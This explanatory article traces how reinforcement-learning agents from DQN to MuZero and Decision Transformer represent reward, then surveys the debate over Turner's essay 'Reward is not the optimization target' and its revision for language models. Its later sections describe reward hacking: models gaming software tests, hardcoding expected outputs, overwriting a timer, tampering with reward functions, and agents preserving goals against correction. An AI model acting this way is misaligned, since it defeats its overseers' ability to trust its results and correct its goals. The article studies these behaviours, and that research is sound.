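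Two more DeepMind agents, Never Give Up and Agent57, grew out of R2D2. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. Both agents add an intrinsic reward, which the software calculates itself and which is higher for unfamiliar situations, to the reward from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × intrinsic reward

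These agents kept R2D2's recurrent design, so they probably kept its reward input too. They have more reason to use one than R2D2 did, because their intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already encountered in the current game, which a single screen can't show.

Agent57's network also receives an index that selects one of 32 combinations of β and the discount factor. It estimates the returns from game points and novelty separately, then multiplies the novelty return by β and adds it to the points return. Suppose moving left is worth 5 in points and 1 in novelty, and moving right is worth 4.5 in points and 4 in novelty. With β at 0, the agent moves left. With β at 0.3, left is worth 5.3 and right is worth 5.7, so it moves right. Changing the input can therefore change which kind of reward the agent pursues without changing the weights.

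Reward also affects Agent57's play through a controller outside the network. At the start of each game, the controller chooses the index based on the total points each choice earned in earlier games, treating the 32 settings as the arms of a bandit. It keeps running during evaluation, so even with frozen weights, the rewards from one game can change how Agent57 plays the next.

### Networks that output a predicted reward

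DeepMind's UNREAL agent, from 2016, both received and predicted reward. Its LSTM took the last reward and action as inputs, and an extra output predicted from three recent images whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Because most steps bring no reward, the training procedure picked examples for this prediction so that half of them did. The prediction was meant to train the image-processing layers, which the policy also used, to respond to things that come before a reward. The agent did not use the prediction to choose actions. DeepMind tested UNREAL on Atari games and in 3D mazes.

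MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses predicted rewards to help choose its moves. Its learned model consists of three connected networks. The representation network turns recent images and actions into a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the resulting reward and next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value estimate and a probability for each action. The Atari version does not receive past rewards as input.

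MuZero picks a move by building a tree of possible futures:

1. It turns the current images into a hidden state, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. It follows actions down the tree. At each step it favours actions that have led to high returns so far, with a bonus for those that look promising but that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches an action that it hasn't tried from that state, it runs the dynamics network to get a predicted reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction network to get that state's value.
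4. It adds up the predicted rewards on the path and the value at the end, discounting the later ones.
5. It updates the average return of every action on the path.
6. It repeats this 50 times for each Atari move, then plays the action from the root that it has tried most often.

The sum in step 4, for a path of n actions, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Suppose MuZero is playing Breakout with a discount factor γ of 0.997 and looks two moves ahead. If it moves right, the predicted rewards are 1 and then 0, and the resulting state has a value of 4. If it moves left, the predicted rewards are 0 and then 1, and the resulting state has a value of 5.

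right: 1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.994 × 4 = 4.98

left: 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 5 = 5.97

Left has the higher predicted return, so the search goes down that branch more often, and MuZero moves left unless deeper paths turn out badly. It gives up a point now because its model predicts more points later. DQN can make the same choice, but it outputs only a total for each action. MuZero predicts the reward at each step separately, so if someone edited the dynamics network to predict 0 reward for broken bricks, the totals would change, and the moves probably would too.

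MuZero therefore represents the next reward in a sense that DQN does not, and it uses that representation to choose actions. This did not give it a clear lead on Atari. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that MuZero beat the human score on 51 games, while R2D2, which has no model, did so on 52.

The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues use predicted reward only during training. Their world model learns from recorded play to predict the next hidden state and the reward. The policy then trains on short imagined sequences, with predicted rewards in place of real ones. During play, the policy picks an action directly from the hidden state, without search. DreamerV2 (2020) applied this approach to Atari, and DreamerV3 (2023) used one set of settings across many kinds of task, including Minecraft. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone,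 by training its policy inside the world model.

In this arrangement, the real reward trains only the predictor, and the predictor trains the policy. This makes possible the same kind of reward hacking that can occur with rewards learned from human feedback.

### A network that receives the return to aim for

The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a desired return as an instruction. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it learned four Atari games from records of DQN's play. For each moment in the records, the researchers calculated the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that moment to the end of the game. The network learned to predict the recorded action from recent returns-to-go, images and actions.

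To make the network play, a user sets a target score. With a target of 90 in Breakout, the network outputs the actions that tended to appear in the recorded games when 90 points were still to come. When the ball breaks a 1-point brick, the software lowers the target to 89 for the next input. A target of 10 should produce worse play, because the network then imitates games that earned few points. The network may fail to reach a target well above any score in the recorded games.

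A Decision Transformer uses information about reward at every step, but it doesn't try to maximize reward. An agent that did would ignore a request for 10 points if it knew how to get 90.

### Stopping the rewards after training

Setting every reward to 0 after training leaves a frozen DQN's play unchanged. The same test gives varied results for these later agents.

| Agent | Where reward appears, apart from the training rule | What happens to play if every reward reads 0 |
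|---|---|---|
| IMPALA on Atari | Nowhere | Stays the same |
| R2D2 | Last reward, as an input | Can change |
| Agent57 | Past game scores, in the controller | The controller can't tell which setting is best |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards, in the search | Stays the same |
| DreamerV2 | Predicted rewards, during training | Stays the same |
| Decision Transformer | Return still to collect, as an input | The target stops falling |
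| Bandit networks | Last reward, as an input | Every pull looks like a failure |

The Atari version of MuZero represents reward more explicitly than any other Atari agent in the table, but a frozen copy can only predict reward, not respond to it. If bricks in Breakout stopped earning points, the agent couldn't detect the change. Its model would still predict a point for each brick, and its search would keep steering towards them.

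### AIXI, which has reward in every percept

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, has both abilities by definition. On every turn it receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its percepts so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward:

chosen action = the a that maximizes Σ 2^(−length of q) × (future reward if q is true and AIXI goes on to act as well as possible)

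The sum runs over all programs q that fit the history. This short form leaves out the details of how AIXI plans its later actions. A 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

AIXI receives reward as part of its percept and chooses actions to maximize it. A recurrent bandit network uses reward only as an input when it chooses an action. The learning algorithm maximizes reward during training by changing the network's weights.

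If a programmer reversed the sign of the reward in the learner's calculation but left the network's input unchanged, the network would still receive the reward as input, but training would make it choose the arm that gives a reward of 0. Receiving reward as an input therefore does not make a network pursue high reward. In AIXI, the preference for high reward is part of the formula, so no training could reverse it.

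The case of the technician who sends a reward by pressing a key is also different for AIXI. Some of the programs it considers contain an emulator that produces the rewards, and others contain a technician. Both kinds fit the history, so AIXI gives weight to both. If a new action could influence the technician, the programs that contain one would predict the result, and AIXI could choose that action without having tried it.

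### A reward input without a concept of reward

The bandit networks show no such foresight, because they can respond to a reward only after pulling an arm and receiving it. A simple rule of changing arms after five failures in a row would also produce the switch after the payoffs swap. A program following this rule would use its past rewards correctly but contain no information about what produces them.

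Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments used 11 arms and games of five pulls. One arm, chosen at random for each game, gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5, so 0.2 meant arm 2. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go to the arm it indicated, for an average of 20.55 points. Trying the other arms in turn until one gave 5 would average 11.

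In this task the researchers gave each possible reward its own input unit, so that exactly one unit was on at a time. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 is larger than 0.2. The network used the unit for 0.2 to identify which arm to pull, as it might have used a picture of the digit 2. The designers called this input a reward, but any other signal carrying the same information would have worked equally well.

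A harder case for this view comes from an experiment that neuroscientists use to detect planning. One action usually leads to room A and another usually leads to room B, but either can lead to the other room, and one room gives a reward far more often. Sometimes the action that usually leads to B leads to A instead, and the agent finds a reward there. An agent that merely repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while one that takes into account where each action usually leads will switch to the other. Wang and colleagues' network switched, even though they had trained it with a model-free method, so it had learned more than to repeat rewarded actions.

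They caution that the pattern has other explanations. The layout was the same in every game, so training could have stored the best action for each room in the weights, and the hidden state only had to record which room held the reward. Even on the more generous reading, the network modeled the rooms and the location of the reward. It did not need to model the system that sent the reward, let alone the fact that reward had changed its weights.

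### Whether these agents seek reward

The argument for calling the bandit networks reward-seeking is that when the payoffs change, they adjust their actions to follow the reward, with no retraining. The network in the 11-arm task also accepts a low reward now for a much larger total later. If "seeking" something means changing one's actions in whatever way brings more of it, then these networks, unlike a frozen DQN, seek reward within the range of games they trained on.

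These agents, however, follow the number in their input. During training, that number was always the same as the reward the learning algorithm used. Afterwards, a researcher could separate the two by showing the network a 1 whenever it pulled the left arm while the environment awarded points for the right. The network would probably stay with the left arm, pursuing an input that used to match the reward signal, much as an agent might pursue a displayed score.

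Bandits also can't show whether an agent meets Turner's stricter definition of a reward optimizer, which requires preferring reward without the task to the task without reward. In a bandit, pulling the rewarded arm is the whole task. The RL² maze would allow a better test because it has a visible target, and reaching that target always brought the reward in training. A researcher could freeze the weights and move the reward from the target to an empty corner. A network that had learned to look for the target would keep going back to it, even though its input would show that the reward was missing. Training would have favored leaving the target only if it had included mazes where the reward moved elsewhere.

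R2D2 is more like that maze network than the bandit networks, because it had a reward input but trained on games whose scoring never changed. The argument for MuZero rests on its search, which chooses actions by adding up rewards. But those rewards are MuZero's own predictions, learned from past play, and they stay the same when the real rewards change.

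## The 2022 argument that reward is not the optimization target, and the agents it assumed

In July 2022, Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay arguing that training an agent with reward does not necessarily give it the goal of getting reward. He had believed that it did while doing a PhD on reinforcement learning. A very capable agent with that goal might wirehead, meaning take control of whatever issues the reward, but Turner argued that this should not be considered likely without an explanation of how the goal would form.

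### From weight changes to goals

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. Because the definition covers only what the agent chooses, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to obtain it. So neither DQN's lack of a reward input nor MuZero's reward predictions determines whether that agent is a reward optimizer.

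His reasoning has four steps:

1. Reward affects an agent by changing its weights. The agent doesn't consult the reward when it chooses an action.
2. Each change strengthens the computations that led to the reward.
3. Early in training, an agent has no thoughts about reward, so training strengthens its thoughts about the task instead.
4. The resulting goals concern things that go along with reward, such as a clean floor. Once the agent understands its own training, it will avoid experiences that would replace those goals.

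Turner concludes that trained agents won't pursue reward as their main goal, though he expects some to care about it a little. He uses "thoughts" as shorthand for computations in a network, and admits that describing weight changes in English could mislead.

He illustrates the first three steps with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and over many meals the person acts more for the sake of reward. Without such a thought, the reward has little to strengthen that could become a desire for reward.

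The fourth step needs an agent that knows how its training works. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press changes the robot's weights, and it gradually learns rules such as "grab the trash when it is in the centre of view". Later, the robot finds out what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself, since its goal is to collect trash and pressing the button would train it to press more often and collect less. He replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests something pleasant.

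Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot could still seize the button to prevent changes to its goals. Pope counts this as seeking power, not reward, but the trainer would lose control of the button either way.

Turner also describes a reward function as a schedule for shaping the agent, whereas many researchers treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is. He points out that designers often add rewards for intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves. DQN's clipped rewards fit his description well, since its designers still judged the program by its unclipped game score.

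Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote a 2019 paper on how trained systems can end up with goals of their own, replied that the paper had already made Turner's basic point. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected to the title in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He distinguished the learning algorithm's target from the trained policy's target, and thought many researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each separately. In DQN, this is the difference between the learner and the network.

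### Proofs that an agent will find the most reward

Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. If these proofs applied to real agents, an agent would end up seizing its reward button whenever doing so gave the highest return, regardless of what it had learned first.

One such method, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. Suppose a reward of 1,000 is 500 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. After enough rounds, that reward adds 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6, to the value of the present situation, so the policy will head toward it rather than toward a single reward of 5 nearby. In Turner's example, the distant reward is a drug on the other side of the world, and a person who chose actions by value iteration would travel there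 to take it.

People don't learn this way, because they don't try everything. Turner points out that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The proofs assume that the agent covers all situations and actions, which no agent in the real world will do, so he thinks nothing follows from them about whether a real agent will wirehead.

Atari agents are a mild example of the same gap. DQN passes value backwards much as value iteration does, but only through moves stored in its replay memory. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play rarely earns the first points, and a reward can't change DQN's weights unless the program reaches it.

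### Which agents fit the argument

"Reward is not the optimization target" uses people and robots as examples, not Atari agents. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. This excludes DQN, which is model-free but learns values, although it includes a PPO agent that plays the same Atari games from the same images.

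The third step doesn't depend on this difference. It requires an agent that starts training with no concept of reward, and DQN is among the clearest cases. Its weights are random at first and its inputs are images. When the agent breaks its first brick, nothing in the network represents reward in any useful sense, and its predictions of the return become accurate only after many updates. A feed-forward PPO agent also starts with no concept of reward.

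DQN fits the fourth step badly, though. To protect its goals, an agent has to foresee how an experience will change its weights. DQN's network estimates values for a few joystick actions, and nothing in its training would lead it to model its own learning process. If the scoring of Breakout changed halfway through training, DQN would gradually learn the new scoring without resistance.

The full argument therefore requires an agent that, like DQN, starts with no representation of its own training, but later comes to understand it and keeps its early goals. The trash robot is one example, and people may be another, since they come to care about friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

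Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model pretrained on a large part of the internet has learned the concept of reward before it receives its first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that such pretraining changes the agent's starting point in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze".

### The correction of November 2022

Turner corrected the second step in November 2022. He had originally written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true in general. In the revised essay, he describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations, which allows for new computations to form.

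One problem with the original wording is that REINFORCE with a baseline makes a move less likely when its return is below the baseline, even if that return is positive.

DQN can do the same. If its estimate for "left" had been 5.0 when the ball broke a brick, and the target was 2.782, the error would have been −2.218. The learner would have lowered its estimate for a move that had just earned a reward. The reward would still have counted in the move's favour, because without it the target would have been 1.782 and the estimate would have fallen further. Whether training strengthens or weakens a move depends on how the result compares with the program's earlier estimate.

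Training also creates new computations. An untrained DQN has random weights, so no part of it responds specifically to tunnels in Breakout. Turner had accepted this in a footnote, using image classifiers as his example. He maintains that each change is small and builds on what the network already computes, so an agent that is dealing with trash will mostly get better at dealing with it.

The same revision softened the third step. Turner had originally written that agents which don't think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers", because there would be no such thoughts to reinforce. He now writes that training could link a prediction that pizza will be rewarding to the movement that lifts the slice, and so create a new motive, but he considers this only one of many directions that learning could take. The revised argument is about which goals are likely, and it no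 longer rules out reward as a goal.

### Agents that plan or keep learning

The claim that an agent doesn't use reward when choosing actions is true of a frozen DQN, which plays the same way with its reward signal disconnected. It is less true of agents that plan, such as MuZero, which adds up predicted rewards before every move, although its network doesn't receive the real rewards as input.

Turner suspects that his conclusions also hold for many planners. He accepts that AIXI would pursue reward, since its formula requires it to, but he doubts that any real training method produces something like AIXI. He doesn't expect a tree search that evaluates positions with a neural network, which is close to MuZero's design, to optimize reward. He suggests that whether an agent does so probably depends mainly on how much of its computation is search at the moment of choice.

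Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with much of the essay but thinks parts of it are too confident. He is reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learning agents because their designs vary so much. He would have limited the argument to a particular class of model-based agents, which he thinks includes the human brain, and concluded only that they won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

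Turner's note and Byrnes's suggestion therefore limit the argument to opposite kinds of agent. The argument's first step fits model-free agents, because they can act without predicting reward, whereas its fourth step fits agents with a model, because they can predict how an experience would affect them and avoid it.

Gwern Branwen rejects the argument for either kind. Branwen calls the class of agents it covers "largely obsolete" and holds that reward is the target of both people and language models. Branwen thinks the argument fails even when restricted to model-free policy gradients, because such a method can train a network that does its own learning. Branwen's evidence is the recurrent network that switches to the other arm of a bandit when the reward moves there, even though its weights are frozen. Branwen's second example is evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan how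 to win a game of Go.

Branwen is right that how a training method works doesn't determine how the trained network works. A simple weight-update rule can produce a network that tracks reward from turn to turn. This refutes any general claim that policy gradients can't produce reward-seeking, but Turner's corrected essay doesn't make that claim. The bandit network doesn't show that reward-seeking in Turner's sense is common, because pulling the arm that gives reward is both its task and its only source of reward.

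### Whether training selects for reward-seeking

The most common objection to Turner is that training keeps whatever earns more reward, so it should end up with agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people generally try to have as many descendants as possible, because evolution selected animals for how many they had.

He adds that training can't select for reward alone. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. No one can tell from the agent's behaviour in training which of the three it pursues.

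For example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a model doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

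Running right had always coincided with reward, so the result supports Turner's view that training can instil a goal that merely coincided with reward. The agent was neither optimizing reward nor pursuing the intended task. It also had no known ability to foresee or resist changes to its weights, so the result doesn't show whether early goals would survive in an agent with that ability.

Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the 2017 paper about training Atari agents from human preferences, thinks that earning reward and completing the task differ too often for Turner's reply to work. Once an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to move agents towards choosing what they expect to bring reward.

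Suppose the trash robot cleans 100 rooms, and its trainer presses the button whenever no trash is visible. The robot can reach the trash can in 95 rooms. In the other five it can't, but it could push the trash under a rug. A robot that aims to get trash into cans earns 95 rewards, while one that aims for the button press earns 100.

Lukas Finnveden, who researches risks from advanced AI, argues that such gaps are normal when people supply the reward. A model trained on human feedback can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the person will rate highest. Byrnes replies that other features of the training method can still favour a policy that earns slightly less.

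Christiano also questions the comparison with evolution. Human brains do many things besides reinforcement learning, so people's failure to pursue reward is weak evidence about machines. Turner finds the human evidence mixed. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, a reward optimizer would make that choice. Turner doesn't think pleasure and the reward signal are the same, but says he doesn't know how they are related.

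### A reward number in the input

The computer engineer Wei Dai described how an agent that receives reward as an input might come to pursue reward as a goal. A curious agent notices the number, finds that it depends on the agent's own behaviour, and considers whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decides against this, training could still make it slightly more likely to decide in favour, because trying to increase the number brings more reward.

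DQN could not take even the first step. R2D2 has the necessary input, although nothing known about it suggests that it got any further.

Pope doubted that training would push the agent in this direction. If the agent never tries to increase the number, no extra reward arrives, so no update favours trying. Matthew Gray, a moderator of LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disagreed. The weights that connect the reward input to the rest of the network exist from the start, so he saw no reason why training couldn't adjust them. Turner answered that an agent that grabs every lollipop it sees may already get all the available reward, in which case thinking about reward won't get it any more.

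A simplified calculation shows how these points fit together. Suppose one weight controls the probability p that the agent aims at reward in a given game, and that otherwise it does the task. The average REINFORCE update to that weight is then proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (return from aiming at reward − return from doing the task)

Training does not make an agent more likely to aim at reward if the agent never does so, as Pope argued, or if it earns the same return either way, as Turner argued. If the agent sometimes aims at reward and earns more when it does, training makes it aim at reward more often.

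In the trash example, the difference in return is 5 for every 100 rooms. With p at 0.5, the product is 0.25 × 5, or 1.25. With p at 0.001, it is about 0.005, so growth starts 250 times more slowly. A habit that can spread quickly once it is common may therefore stay rare for a long time if it starts out rare. This makes the starting point in the third step very important. An agent that begins with no idea of reward has a p close to 0, but a language model may start with a higher one.

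### Avoiding what would change one's goals

Turner's answer to Christiano relies on agents that control what they experience. He describes an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its weights, making it look for blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries. It wants raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Since it never eats the blueberry, training never teaches it to like blueberries.

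Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, found this combination of abilities strange, because an agent that can predict the weight change should also be able to predict the large reward. He expected a planner such as EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, to go straight for the blueberry. Turner replied that people noticed that vices reinforce themselves long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits, and some avoided vices for that reason.

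Whether the agent takes the blueberry depends on how it scores its plans. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards and gives no weight to later changes in its own network, so it would take the blueberry if its model predicted the reward of 100. A planner that scores each future by the number of raspberries in it would avoid the blueberry. Turner's example assumes this kind of planner, but the trained agents known to plan on Atari score plans by predicted reward, as MuZero does.

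Byrnes gives a more familiar version of the example. A sensible agent won't drop an anvil on its head to find out what happens, so designers will want it to use foresight when it explores. The same foresight would let it avoid an addictive drug, and an agent that already cares about its task could avoid wireheading in the same way. Byrnes is glad that an agent could refuse to wirehead, but he worries that it could also preserve goals its designers still wanted to correct.

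Christiano thinks avoiding some experiences would protect the original goal only if reward matched the task almost perfectly everywhere else. The trash robot may stay away from the button, but it will still enter rooms where hiding the trash earns reward. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, adds that agents in complicated environments get rewarded for trying new things. Training would therefore strengthen curiosity, which might lead an agent to the experiences it would have to avoid.

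Charlie Steiner, also an alignment researcher, proposed a test in a small grid world. The agent has a simple task near its starting point. Later, a machine in another part of the grid sets a row of buttons, and their final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of games the machine sets a pattern that matches how well the agent did the task, and in the rest it sets one at random. The agent could ignore the buttons and do the task, or go over and set them itself.

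Steiner expected an ordinary agent to learn the task but never master the buttons if most random patterns gave poor rewards. He expected a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to set the buttons. He was most confident that Agent57 would learn to do so, because its designers had built it to explore. Turner hadn't studied Agent57 but predicted that it wouldn't optimize reward in the cases he had in mind.

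Agent57's extra reward for unfamiliar situations would probably lead it to the buttons early, before it had stable goals to protect. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how trainers arrange the agent's surroundings.

### Language models arrive knowing about reward

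In 2022, Turner imagined an early agent, a robot rewarded for putting away trash in a blue room. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to think "if I put this trash away, I'll get reward" than "if I put this trash away, the wall will be blue", because both thoughts would come true every time.

The answer works for DQN, which starts with neither thought, but not for a language model. Before anyone trains it with reward, a language model has learned from text about AI systems and how reward trains them. That text gives it a basis for connecting its situation with reward, but not with blue walls.

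Turner came to agree. In 2025 he added a note under his old answer, saying he hadn't understood that pretraining would make such thoughts possible early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen them. In a follow-up essay on LessWrong, dated 19 December 2025, he withdrew the argument that agents early in training can't know about reward. He said that in 2022 he had mostly been thinking about robots that learn from scratch and hadn't understood language models well.

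He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have read that smart AIs always seek reward, and may do the same once they regard themselves as smart AIs. Models have also turned out to follow instructions well, so someone could make one prioritize reward by telling it to. Finally, by his original reasoning, reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward if the model has them from the start.

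Turner still stands by his main claims that reward isn't an agent's goal by definition and that a reward function in a realistic setting doesn't represent a goal. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't, on its own, turn a system into a reward optimizer. The two claims hold regardless of what an agent has read, but one of the reasons for the prediction no longer holds, and for language models the prediction now rests more on experiments.

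### Reward hacking and reward optimization

By 2025, language models were well known for reward hacking, which many people took as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it.

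Suppose a programmer asks a model for code that sorts lists, and a test checks that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The model games the specification if it writes code that always prints "1, 2, 3". It tampers with the reward if it changes the grading software to report a perfect score. Turner regards nearly all reward hacking seen so far as specification gaming. The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon for points is also an example of specification gaming, since it did not alter the scoring system.

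Some cases are hard to classify. A commenter described an AI that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always returned 0. The reward would be the same whether or not the timer is part of the reward function, but this was tampering only if it is. If the reward function only reads the timer, as a robot's trainer might read a camera, the AI just fed the reward function false information.

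Critics don't think this distinction settles the matter. Branwen cites the reward hacking of Anthropic's Claude models as a sign that they optimize reward. In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi, a mathematician who works on AI safety, praised the essay for showing that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. He later withdrew the review, then restored it with a clarification. He considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on software tests as an example. Turner describes similar behaviour by the same model as "specification gaming".

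Turner's main experimental evidence comes from Anthropic, which tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A system that reliably preferred reward to the task would surely have done so more often, if it recognized the opportunity. But tampering is only one way to pursue reward. A model might complete every task honestly because it expects that to bring the most reward, and Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable way to identify such a motive.

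He has said what would falsify his prediction. A published result would have to show a system that, more than 70% of the time and across varied situations, chooses reward without completing the task. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that tell the system to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, which is a stricter condition than the 2022 definition, which depended only on which of two outcomes the agent would choose.

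A second prediction is about whether reinforcement learning alone can produce a reward optimizer, without help from stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could test this by trying to repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI. They can also vary what a model reads. In a 2025 study, Anthropic wrote one set of documents about a fictional Claude driven to maximize reward and another set opposing reward hacking, then trained models on one set or the other. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the comparison mainly tested the effect of what the documents claimed about Claude, rather than how often they mentioned the topic.

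### Models that reason about their graders

Some language models do think about how their work will be judged. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task the model was given. This behaviour appeared even in ordinary coding tasks such as fixing bugs, where models considered what graders and hidden tests were likely to check.

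Metagaming was rare in everyday use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only reasoning that a model wrote down, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible there as training continues.

Such reasoning contradicts the third step of Turner's argument for these models, because the thoughts he assumed were absent occur during training. It doesn't make the models reward optimizers, because a model might consider the grader either to get a high score or to infer what the user wants from the grader's likely checks. OpenAI also cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model treats satisfying the grader as an end or as a means to something else.

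Højmark and colleagues are developing a way to measure reward-seeking, meaning the pursuit of what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. Their method gives copies of a model different beliefs about what the grader prefers, then gives them the same request. A difference in their answers would suggest that the model follows the grader. The test would not work on a frozen DQN, because its network has no beliefs about a grader to change.
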